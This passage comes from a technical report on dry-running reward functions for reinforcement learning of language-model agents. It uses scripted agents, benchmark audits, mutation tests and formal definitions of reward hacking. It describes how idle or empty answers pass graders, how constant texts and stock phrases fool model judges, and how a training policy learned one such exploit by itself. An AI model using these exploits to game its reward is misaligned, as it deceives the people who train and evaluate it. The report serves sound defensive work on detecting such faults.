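If the designer charges 0.1 for every repair action the agent undoes, the loop earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state of the task a number, called its potential Φ, that expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for a step is then the change in potential:

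```
extra reward for one step  =  γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

with γ = 1, over an episode of T steps:

(Φ1 − Φ0) + (Φ2 − Φ1) + ... + (ΦT − Φ(T−1))  =  ΦT − Φ0
```

Here γ is the discount factor, which is normally 1 in language-model training. The intermediate potentials then cancel when the extra rewards are added up. A loop ends in the state where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero however many times the agent repeats it. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the extra reward for the whole episode is −Φ0, which depends only on the starting state. Every agent that starts there gets the same extra amount, so the ranking of the agents doesn't change. With a discount factor below 1, the same terms cancel once each step's reward is discounted.

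In the repair task, let the potential be 0.1 for each repair action currently in place, and zero when the episode ends. The agent gains 0.1 for each of the first nine actions. The tenth action ends the episode, so the agent loses the accumulated 0.9 and receives the reward of 1. The table compares this with the one-way bonus, and with a faulty version in which the code does not set the potential to zero at the time limit.

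| Agent | One-way bonus | Potential-based | Potential kept at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the service in 10 steps | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loops for 100 steps | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops for 90 steps, then repairs | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Does nine actions, then waits | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The faulty version gives an agent that stops just before the end almost as much reward as one that finishes. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cover this case in the conditions for the guarantee, which require the potential to be zero in every terminal state and wherever training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

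The potential must also depend on the state and not on the action that led there. It may change over time, an extension that the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit to Devlin and Kudenko. The shaping formula and the training algorithm must use the same discount factor. Klassen adds that when this factor is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state where no more reward is available. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the original reward or how actions change the state, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

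The guarantee preserves the original reward's ranking, including its faults. In the table, the quick repair scores the same as the one made after 90 wasted steps because the original reward doesn't depend on speed. A designer may also want a bonus to affect the ranking. For example, the bonus for reading new files in *MLOps Pipeline Debugger* isn't potential-based, because the agent keeps it at the end.

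The designer can check the shaping code directly in a dry run by scoring every scripted agent from the same starting state, with shaping on and then off. If γ is 1, the difference between the two scores should be the same for every agent. If an agent's difference doesn't match the others, the designer can look for the fault in that agent's run.

Correct shaping has no effect if group-relative training uses only each attempt's total reward, because the shaping adds the same amount to every attempt in a group and the trainer subtracts the group's average. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards step by step, and even then it may not. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential function. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of the value of each action were 0, but when they were −1 or 1 it still hadn't settled on a good route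 after 100,000 training steps.

### A script for a small power grid

*GridOps*, by the Hugging Face user 77ethers (2026), simulates the electricity supply of 100 Indian homes over three days. Each hour, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge a battery, how much diesel to burn and how much to cut demand. The national grid covers the rest up to a limit, and demand beyond that causes a blackout. Half of the final grade depends on cost, a quarter on avoiding blackouts and a quarter on avoiding diesel.

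The environment comes with a script, *oracle_test.py*, that runs an oracle, an idle agent and two repeaters on three tasks. The published scores are:

| Policy | Normal summer | Heatwave | Crisis with grid outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Do nothing | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Always discharge the battery | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Always run diesel | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The formula explains why the idle agent gets about half marks. It burns no diesel, which earns the full 0.25 for that part. The documentation gives its blackout rate as 3.6%, which earns another 0.24. That makes 0.49 before it has saved any money. This isn't necessarily wrong, since the oracle scores much higher, but someone who saw a trained model score 0.5 could easily mistake it for a half-competent operator.

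The documentation also warns that an agent's "score collapses" if it always discharges the battery, but such an agent ties with one that does nothing. The battery holds 500 kilowatt-hours and can release 100 kilowatts, so it is empty after five hours at most, and the agent is effectively idle for the other 67 hours. A written ranking would have exposed the mismatch, but the script only prints the scores.

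Its oracle follows hand-written rules about the time of day, the price and the battery, and has no access to hidden information, so it isn't an oracle in this report's sense either. The language model Grok-4 beat it on all three tasks, by 0.01 or 0.02. A script like this is a useful competent baseline, but it can't show whether the grader gives full credit to the best possible plan.

The most serious gap is that the script reads only the final grade, while training would use the reward the environment gives at each step. 77ethers describes that reward as aligned with the grade, but the script discards it. The script also has no looping agent, although the documentation lists two penalties meant to stop loops. A battery wear penalty discourages endless charging and discharging, and a startup penalty discourages switching the diesel generator on and off. Adding two agents of a few lines each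 and summing their step rewards would test both penalties. A script for another environment, rampluto's *env_test.py*, does print the reward for each step, but it runs a single fixed sequence of actions on a clean scenario, so it has no other agent for comparison.

### How well idle agents do on published tasks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected known faults and good practices into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in how they measured success, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

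One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers under a company's rules. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a strong model when τ-bench appeared, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another scripted agent, which dumped the entire database into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because on some tasks the grader only checked whether the reply contained a piece of text.

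Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the idle agent. τ-bench can require success in all of several attempts, which lowers the scores of erratic agents. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it still scores 38% however many attempts are required. To fix the grader, the designer could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer the reason for the refusal.

The checklist includes an automatic oracle to show that tasks are solvable, and published scores for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. An idle agent can't replace the oracle because it never uses the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that a benchmark's score depends on its tools, whatever the benchmark uses as ground truth, and an idle agent would get the same score if every tool were broken.

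In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, and found that its grader never compared submissions with the true records. The agent has to fetch trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates, and submit the records with a summary and a log. The grader only compared the number of records with the number stated in the agent's own summary. An empty file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.65 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. When correct records came with a summary that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398.

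The software around the model also hid the problem. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically, so even weak models benefited from it. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model got 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then made the models do this work themselves and scored the records against the truth. Eight models that had scored about the same now ranged from 0.974 to 0. In a test with seven of the models, neither change alone separated them. A dry run should therefore include a script that makes no decisions and leaves everything to the surrounding software. The reward is measuring the software if this script does nearly as well as the oracle.

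Other benchmarks pass these tests. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) has 16 microscope image analysis tasks built from published biological studies. Its scorer gave about 1.0 to the true results, and 0 to both an empty folder and a folder that contained only a written report. BIABench also uses a model to judge the quality of the agent's method, and that judge gave the report no credit.

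### When a language model gives the score

A model judge takes the task, the agent's answer and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. It can accept correct answers in wordings that no parser would handle. But its output can also depend on features of the text unrelated to correctness, so the designer needs scripted agents that differ in exactly those features.

| Archetype | Intended score | Fault it can expose |
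|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | The minimum | The judge fills in what is missing |
| Fluent text without content | The minimum | Tone and layout earn marks |
| Correct answer in plain style | Full marks | Correct answers need decoration |
| The same answer, padded | No higher than the plain one | Length earns marks |

The plain and padded answers must contain the same facts. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the plain one first, then pad it by repeating the question, announcing what comes next or praising the method. The fluent answer, unlike the keyword spammer for rule-based graders, should contain no terms from the reference answer, so that any marks it gets come from style.

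The designer has to score each archetype many times because a judge may give different verdicts on the same text. If the judge accepts an empty answer 5% of the time, the designer has a 5% chance of seeing this error in one trial, a 64% chance in 20 trials, and a 95% chance in 60. Such a rare error still matters because a training run gives the policy many thousands of chances to trigger it and be rewarded.

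The designer also needs to repeat trials when the judge gives marks on a scale. If a judge's marks out of ten typically vary by one point, detecting a half-point bonus for padding with reasonable confidence takes about 63 marks for each of the two correct answers. The trials should cover different questions, since even a judge that always gives the same verdict on one question may give a wrong verdict on another. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues also includes evidence that a judge is accurate, agrees with people and is consistent with itself.

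Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested judges with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. In one benchmark, GPT-4 compared answers to 805 instructions with another model's answers. Constant texts that contained only self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1%. A designer who had tried only these would have approved the judge. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant text whose structure confused the judge about which answers it was comparing, and its win rate was 76.8%. An automated search for better versions of the text raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The search didn't use the benchmark's questions.

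The constant text's 86.5% win rate includes a correction for length, which the benchmark added to stop padded answers from winning. Without the correction, its win rate was 76.9%. The correction added almost ten points because the text was short, so a designer who adds a penalty for padding should test the empty answer again.

A policy in training may find such a text without a researcher's help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had learned to write only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, in fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept marking it correct even though it had been given the reference answer. In the *Gaia2* experiments, too, the policy found its exploit against the judge on its own.

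Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten trivial responses, including a blank, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. On a set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%, so larger models were not necessarily harder to fool. Acceptance rates also depended heavily on the questions. One model trained specifically to check answers accepted a blank 27% of the time on the general questions and 67% of the time on a set of mathematics problems.

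These judges date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest rejected most of the trivial responses. The figures are weak evidence about current frontier models, but teams often choose a small or cheap judge for training because it must score many attempts. The designer should therefore test the judge that training will use, with the same prompt and settings.

Zhao and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several verdicts did not reliably help. If a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, a majority vote will accept it even more often. Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help either. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, so that it compared only the response and the reference answer, helped substantially.

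Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted almost none of the trivial responses and agreed with human graders about as well as the best judges in the comparison. The 32-billion-parameter version was nearly as resistant, although on one set of questions it still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. They kept the ten test responses out of the training data. A designer who retrains a judge needs to keep the archetypes out of the training data too, or write new ones for the test, because a judge can learn to reject four particular texts and still accept similar ones.

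## Running the test and reading its failures

Once the designer has defined the archetypes and their intended scores, a short program can run the test and stop the training job if the actual scores don't match. The designer still has to decide how many episodes to run, work out what a failure means, and check that the test can detect faults.

### The run in order

The designer first fixes the tasks and the random seeds. A seed is the number a random generator starts from, so the same seed always produces the same faults, hints and guesses. With fixed seeds, anyone can repeat a failure and study it. The tasks and the agents need different seeds, though. If the code that builds the tasks picks the true cause with seed 7, and the blind guesser picks from the same list with seed 7, they may make the same choice every time, which would give the guesser a perfect score.

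The program runs every archetype on every family of tasks. A family is a group of tasks with the same format or the same kind of difficulty, such as faults with complete logs, with missing logs or with misleading logs. An average over all the tasks can hide a failure in one family. For example, if the parser can't read any answer in a family that makes up a tenth of the data, and an unreadable answer earns −1.67, the oracle still averages 0.73.

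For each episode, the program saves the agent's text, the parsed answer, every component of the reward and the total. If the oracle scores 0.8, the saved components might show that its diagnosis earned 1 and a length penalty took off 0.2. The program should also save errors. Reward code often catches its own errors and returns a fixed number, so that one bad episode can't stop a long training run, but a crash then looks like a bad answer. Bathla changed the graders in *Navital Gym* to report the name of any rule that crashes.

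```
for family in families:
    for seed in seeds:
        task = make_task(family, seed)
        for agent in archetypes:
            text         = agent.write_reply(task, own_seed(agent, seed))
            answer       = training_parser(text)
            total, parts = reward(answer, task)
            save(family, seed, agent, text, answer, parts, total)

stop training if any record is missing
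stop training if any family fails a check on values, order or gaps
```

Value checks compare an agent's score with the number the designer calculated. Under the rescaled Brier score, the oracle must get 1 and the hedger 0. Order checks test whether the scores follow the written ranking. Gap checks test whether one agent beats another by at least a minimum the designer sets. The honest agent with the 60% hint should beat the hedger by 0.22, so the designer might require at least half that, or 0.11.

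A loose threshold can make a check nearly worthless. A check might require only that the oracle's average reward be positive, to show that an agent can succeed at the task. The oracle would then pass with an average of 0.11 even if the parser rejected a third of its answers at −1.67 each.

When a check fails, the program should exit with an error that keeps the training job from starting, because nobody may read a printed warning. A designer with plenty of generated tasks can instead drop the ones that fail, as *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* does. The dropped tasks are then worth counting, because if the program throws away 40% of the generated tasks, the fault is more likely to be in the reward than in the tasks.

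### How many episodes to run

The oracle gets the same score on every sound task, so one episode is enough to measure its average score. It should still run on every task in the dataset, because any task can have its own error. A random sample of 133 tasks has an 88% chance of missing an error that affects one task in a thousand.

Agents that depend on luck need repeated episodes. Under the rescaled Brier score, the blind guesser gets 1 a quarter of the time and −1.67 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.15. The standard error measures how far an average over n episodes typically lies from the true average:

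```
standard error  =  standard deviation / √n

0.1  =  1.155 / √n      so   n ≈ 133
```

With 133 episodes, the guesser's average will fall between −1.2 and −0.8 about 95% of the time. The designer rarely needs that much precision, since most checks only compare two agents to see which scores higher. The number of episodes needed then depends on the gap between their average scores. The next table shows how many episodes make the gap three times its standard error, so that chance reverses the order about once in 740 runs.

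| Comparison | Expected gap | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedger above blind guesser | 1.00 | 12 |
| Honest agent above hedger | 0.22 | 71 |
| Honest agent above exaggerator, same hints | 0.24 | 63 |
| Honest agent above exaggerator, different hints | 0.24 | 295 |
| Hedger above exaggerator | 0.03 | 21,600 |

Giving the honest agent and the exaggerator the same hints cuts the sampling needed to about a fifth, because a run of bad hints then lowers both scores. Sampling is impractical for the hedger and the exaggerator, but it is also unnecessary. The designer can score the exaggerator once with a right hint and once with a wrong one, then weight the two scores by 0.6 and 0.4 to get the exact expected score, −0.026.

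With 50 checks, each set at three standard errors, a sound reward function fails at least one by chance in about 1 run in 15. If a designer suspects bad luck, they can repeat the failed comparison with new seeds and more episodes, and record that they did so, but changing the seeds until everything passes makes the test useless.

On longer tasks, a random agent may succeed so rarely that a short test records no successes. After 133 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 2%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures in a row. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive environments with several levels each, gives a random player up to 50,000 steps and requires that it beat no level. In a second test of 1,000,000 steps, the player may beat only tutorial levels. The benchmark also replays its developers' recorded actions to confirm that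 they still give the same results.

### How SciResearch-Eval ran its gate

*SciResearch-Eval* describes its gate in enough detail to copy. In each task, an agent has to find three thermal properties of a material sample. It starts with the results of one heating experiment, may design four more, and can fit the data with a simulator of heat conduction. The simulator may have a hidden flaw. For example, its time steps may be too coarse, or it may leave out a glued joint in the sample. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

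The benchmark grades these ranges with the interval score, a proper scoring rule in which lower is better. The score is the width of the range on a logarithmic scale plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the truth. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

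The table shows some of the gate's checks on scripted policies for the first three families of tasks.

| What the gate required | Result |
|---|---|
| On the three properties, the oracle beats a careful heuristic, which beats naive fitting | 0.009, 0.018 and 1.54 |
| The same order holds for predicting a measurement the agent may not run | 1, 6 and 206 |
| The heuristic chooses the right next experiment more often than a random policy | 100% and 11% |
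| A policy that always rejects the simulator fails on tasks where the simulator is sound | 0% right |
| A policy that always blames numerical settings is right when they are at fault and wrong when physics is missing | 100% and 0% |

The heuristic has no hidden information, yet its score on the properties is only twice the oracle's. The naive policy's score is 85 times the heuristic's. An agent can therefore do well on these tasks by working carefully, and a careless agent does much worse. Testing only an oracle and a random agent could not have shown this.

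The policies that always reject the simulator, or always blame its settings, represent habits that a model could learn instead of judging each task. About 30% of the tasks are controls, in which nothing is wrong, to expose the habit of always rejecting. Without these controls, an agent that distrusted every simulator would appear to have good judgment.

Two later families of tasks use controls more strictly. In one, called T5, the simulator is too coarse and also lacks some real physics. The shortcut is to fix the coarse settings and then trust the result. The gate required this shortcut to fail on the T5 tasks and succeed on controls where coarse settings were the only problem. On the T5 tasks, the shortcut scored 1.884 and its ranges never contained the truth, while a policy that also estimated the simulator's error scored 0.904. On the controls, the shortcut scored 0.023 and naive fitting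 scored 1.244.

A grader must meet both conditions. A gate that tested only the difficult tasks would have passed a grader that wrongly penalized every agent for fixing the settings. The T6 family works the same way. The agent gets several candidate simulators, and a policy that compares them must pick the true one more often than a policy that keeps the first one that fits. On controls, the comparing policy must keep the simulator it was given.

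The four-cause task could use such a pair of conditions. Suppose a script names the disk as the cause whenever the logs contain a disk warning. It should score about as well as the oracle when the disk really is full, but when the warning is misleading, it should score far below an agent that reads further.

All the checks passed, but some of them are weak. The humbler policy on T5 still missed the truth more than half the time, and none of the four T5 checks includes the oracle, so the gate didn't show that a good score was possible there. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, later scored about 0.02 on T5. On T6, the comparing policy was right 100% of the time and the lazy one 83%. A single task in a set of six would make that much difference, but the gate required no minimum gap. The listed checks also leave out a keyword search that was supposed to detect whether an agent had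 named the hidden flaw, and it proved faulty. When two language models reviewed the same conclusions, only 64% of the search's matches were correct diagnoses.

The project has so far used the gate only for a benchmark. All nine models tested did well on the controls, with median scores of 0.010 or better, so none of them was relying on blanket distrust. The project plans to train models on these tasks with GRPO but has not yet done so, and nobody knows what a policy would learn from thousands of episodes of trying to lower the interval score.

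### From symptom to cause

A failed check shows which agent got the wrong score, and the pattern of scores often narrows down the reason. The table uses the rescaled Brier score, which should give the oracle 1 and the hedger 0.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle below the maximum | The parser rejects its format; the answer key has an odd spelling; an unrelated penalty applies | Read the components of its worst episode |
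| Hedger above zero | A bonus for format or effort; a lenient threshold; a wrong constant | Score it again with every bonus off |
| Wrong agent at exactly zero | The code clips negative scores; it catches an error and returns 0; it finds no answer | Submit the same wrong answer with less confidence and see if the score changes |
| Random agent near the oracle | The true answer is always in the same position; most of the reward goes to every agent; agent and task share a seed | Shuffle the options and change the agent's seed |
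| Archetypes tied | The formula ignores confidence; the code clips or rounds; both agents trigger the same error | Compare their parsed answers |

An average of exactly zero is the most suspicious of these results. The confidently wrong agent should average −1.56, and a correct calculation is unlikely to give a round number. Programs also tend to return zero when they haven't computed anything.

A score of zero can look like success even when the checker has failed. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested programs that check answers by feeding them deliberately wrong ones. An open-source validator called jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them, so it never judged them. Ray therefore recommends counting parsing errors separately from rejections.

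A failure may come from the reward, a bug in the archetype's script, or a mistake in the intended score, such as one calculated by assuming that all the causes are equally common. The designer can usually tell which from the saved text and components. If the designer decides that the intended ranking was wrong, they should write down why before changing it, because otherwise it is tempting to adjust the ranking until it fits the scores.

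After any repair, the designer should rerun every archetype on every family, and it helps to make one repair at a time. Ray started with a checker for tool calls that accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, checking the values passed to the tool reduced it to 187, and three more checks reduced it to zero. Someone who had added all five at once would not have known which check caught the most wrong calls, or which to suspect if the checker started rejecting correct ones.

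Repairs can change scores substantially. Bathla corrected errors in *Navital Gym*'s tasks and graders and then graded the models again. Out of 321 tasks, the number solved rose from 264 to 315 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 177 to 205 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so each saved record should include the version of the reward code.

### Checking that the test can fail

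A test that always passes is worse than no test, because people rely on it. One way to write such a test is to use a condition that is always true. Suppose a designer wants to confirm that the task description doesn't reveal the answer, and writes

```
assert "true_cause" not in text or "true_cause" in text
```

An assertion that holds for every possible text can't detect a fault, and the same is true, less obviously, of a check that runs on no data. In Python, `all()` returns `True` for an empty list, so if someone misspells the name of a task family and the program finds no episodes for it, every check on that family can pass. The program should therefore also stop when records are missing.

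Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, calls this a vacuous pass, which happens when a verifier accepts something without making a comparison it was supposed to make. Hill's program, which verifies evidence for published claims, had 112 statements that could reject a submission. Hill deleted them one at a time and reran the tests each time, and every test still passed for 75 of them.

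Mutation testing means deleting or altering code to see whether the tests fail. The earlier advice to break the reward function on purpose and see whether an archetype moves out of its expected place is an example. The next table shows the average scores under the correct rescaled Brier score and four faulty versions. The confidently wrong agent picks its false cause at random.

| Agent | Correct | Sign flipped | Option index shifted by one | Clipped at zero | Divided by 2 instead of 0.75 |
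|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | −1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest agent, 60% hint | 0.22 | 1.78 | −0.36 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Exaggerator, same hint | −0.03 | 2.03 | −1.22 | 0.60 | 0.615 |
| Uniform hedger | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Blind guesser | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Confidently wrong, 0.97 | −1.56 | 3.56 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.04 |

If the sign is flipped, the code adds the error instead of subtracting it. The oracle makes no error, so it still gets exactly 1, and a designer who tested only the oracle would miss the fault. The other agents reveal it by scoring higher than the oracle. If the index is shifted, the code compares the answer with the next cause on the list. The oracle then gets the lowest possible score, but the hedger and the guesser score the same as before, because neither favours the true cause.

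Clipping the reward at zero leaves the oracle and the hedger at their correct values. But it removes every penalty for being wrong, so the guesser beats the hedger and the exaggerator beats the honest agent. A designer might add such a clip for a harmless reason, such as another part of the program expecting rewards between 0 and 1.

Dividing by the wrong constant leaves all the agents in the intended order, so checks on order can't catch the mistake, but checking that the hedger scores exactly 0 does. The mistake matters if the code gives 0 for a missing answer, for the reason given in an earlier section.

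A fifth fault, giving 0 for a missing answer instead of −1.67, doesn't change any of the six agents' scores because all six always answer. The ranking alone reveals three of the five faults, adding the checks on values reveals a fourth, and adding an agent that submits nothing reveals the fifth.

The designer has to decide what counts as catching a fault. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) compared several definitions for learning systems and found that the choice can affect whether a fault counts as caught. For a dry run, it makes sense to count a fault as caught when at least one check stops the run. The wrong constant changes five of the six scores, but training still goes ahead if no check fails.

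Some planted faults do no harm. For example, the designer might remove the check that the probabilities add up to 1 when the reward is the rescaled Brier score. That score penalizes the error on each cause separately, so an agent still does best by reporting what it believes, and one that gives every cause a probability of 1 gets −3. The designer can leave this fault out of the count, but should write down why, because it would become harmful if somebody changed the formula to, say, the logarithmic score, which gives the same agent full marks.

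Real mistakes are the best source of faults to plant. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) collected faults from public reinforcement learning projects and based its planted faults on them. A team can do the same with the history of its own reward code.

Designers can also plant errors in an agent's work without changing the reward function. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, started from correct solutions to tasks in simulated apps and business software. AppWorld's checker rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out or falsified some of the work. Abrich then repeated the last action in 48 correct runs, and 39 still passed. In 33 of those 39, the repetition added no record, but in the other six it had an unwanted effect, such as sending a coworker the same payment request twice. WorkArena's checker, when called once after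 the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in.

Abrich wrote these errors after reading the checkers' code, so the numbers don't measure how common such gaps are. But both checkers tested for the requested change more thoroughly than for other changes. Adding one line to count new records in each of the two affected AppWorld templates made the checker reject all six duplicates and still pass all six correct runs. Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and train on one of these templates, so they would give the duplicate payment request full reward.

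Abrich had to check the database independently to tell the 33 apparently harmless repetitions from the six harmful ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) builds its own tests for a similar problem by changing one step in an oracle's list of actions, replaying the list in a fresh environment and confirming that the new run differs from the original. One change skips the refund eligibility check and refunds the full price. That is the right amount for some orders, so a grader that checks only the outcome should accept those runs.

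### Replays and short training runs

Several checks take more compute than a dry run but less than a full training run. Hugging Face's *How to turn a game into an RL environment* (2026) describes a project that used three of them. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play GeoGuessr, a game in which the player looks around a street scene and guesses its location. The main training run took about ten hours on four GPUs and cost about $100.

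The easiest of these checks is a replay, which runs the reward function on episodes that real models have already played. The team's first reward fell steeply with distance from the true location, subtracted a small penalty for every action, and never went below zero. When they ran 200 recorded episodes through it, 77 got exactly 0. A guess that was 3,324 km off scored the same as one that was 18,723 km off. With group-relative training, the model would therefore have learned nothing from more than a third of the tasks.

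The new reward, with d for the distance in kilometres, was

```
score   =  0.5 × exp(−d / 1492.7)  +  0.5 × exp(−d / 5000)
reward  =  min(1, score) × (1 − min(cost, 0.2))
```

The slower second term still separates bad guesses from each other. Before the action penalty, the two guesses now earn 0.31 and 0.01. Applying the penalty as a multiplier also keeps the reward from reaching zero. Two scripted agents, 4,000 km and 12,000 km off, could have revealed the tie as well, but the replay also showed that real models made such guesses all the time. The replay needs no graphics processor and no new model calls if the team has already tested some models on the tasks, as this team had.

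The next check runs a real model through the whole training loop without updating it. The team could do this from a laptop, with the model running elsewhere. They found three bugs this way, each of which produced a reward of exactly 0. In one, the environment gave the model's limit as 24 turns, but the trainer stopped it after 12. The model paced its work for 24 turns, and none of six episodes reached an answer. A scripted oracle that answers on its first turn would not have reached the 12-turn limit.

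If both checks pass, the team can train the model repeatedly on just two to four tasks. This is called overfitting and is normally a mistake, but here it tests whether the parts work together. The reward should climb almost to its maximum on tasks the model has seen a hundred times. If it doesn't, either the model can't do the task, or the reward or the software connecting the two is broken. The team estimates that the test costs a few dollars. The team also recommends watching how many groups have identical rewards, because a small rise in the average reward over two steps may be noise. According to the write-up, Mercor (2026) gives the same advice in a guide to training a model with 397 billion parameters, so the check applies to large projects too.

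The check that takes the most compute is a short training run on the real tasks. OpenEnv, a framework for training environments that Hugging Face and Meta launched in October 2025, may one day require one. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, a proposal by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, lists 11 acceptance tests for environments shared on the OpenEnv hub. The last is a run of about 500 steps on a known model, which has to produce "signal". The proposal doesn't define signal or name the model. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* lists automatic validation among the project's future work.

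At the GeoGuessr run's price per step, 500 steps would cost about $50. Fewer might be enough, since the model's score on tasks it had not trained on rose from 0.48 to 0.64 in the first 200 steps and hardly changed in the next 800. By step 200, the model had also almost stopped looking around and was guessing after a single turn. The rising score didn't show this, so a team that does a short run should also read some of the episodes.

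The proposal's other ten tests cover matters such as packaging, file layout and digital signatures. According to its introduction, a useful environment must not be prone to reward hacking, but none of the 11 tests checks for that. A hackable reward can even do better in the learnability run, since a cheat is often easier to learn than the task. Under the lenient rule in the four-cause task, a 500-step run would record a strong signal as the model learned to hedge across the four causes.

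## What a passed test does not show

A failed dry run proves that the reward function has a fault, even if other agents get good results. Passing shows only that the reward function works for the agents tested, and a language model can respond to a single fault in more ways than anyone could script. Even a reward that ranks every possible answer correctly can train a model badly, because the training algorithm transforms the scores before using them.

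### Why a few agents can't prove a reward safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the reward that the designer wrote, called the proxy, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies a and b such that

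```
J_proxy(a) > J_proxy(b)   and   J_true(a) < J_true(b)
```

where J is a policy's expected return. If the set contains no such pair, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return, and the proxy is unhackable on that set. A dry run is a search for such a pair, with the designer's written ranking in place of the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, it has eight possible plans, and the proxy never scores a worse plan above a better one. A designer could script all eight plans, and the proxy would pass the test.

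The proxy can rank robots wrongly when a robot varies its plan from day to day, even if every daily plan is one of the eight tested. One robot always cleans just the attic, so its proxy return and true return are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic on half of the days, so its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 1.5. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although its true return is lower.

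Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a proxy unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, though it may tie them. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some unhackable proxy differs from the true reward. Across all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. Leaving out policies that have low proxy returns or act very randomly doesn't change this. A set of archetypes is finite, so a flawed reward can pass on all of them, just as very different penalties for a wrong diagnosis produced the same ranking. A language model samples its words at random, so the stricter result is the relevant one for training.

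The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference in return and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. The result therefore means that checking the order of a few agents can't prove a reward safe, but it doesn't imply that training will go wrong.

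### Proxies that stop working under training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers imagine how agents normally behave and write a reward that suits that behaviour. They therefore call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. The base policy could be the model before training, for example. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre trained model therefore doesn't count as hacking if it is still better than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

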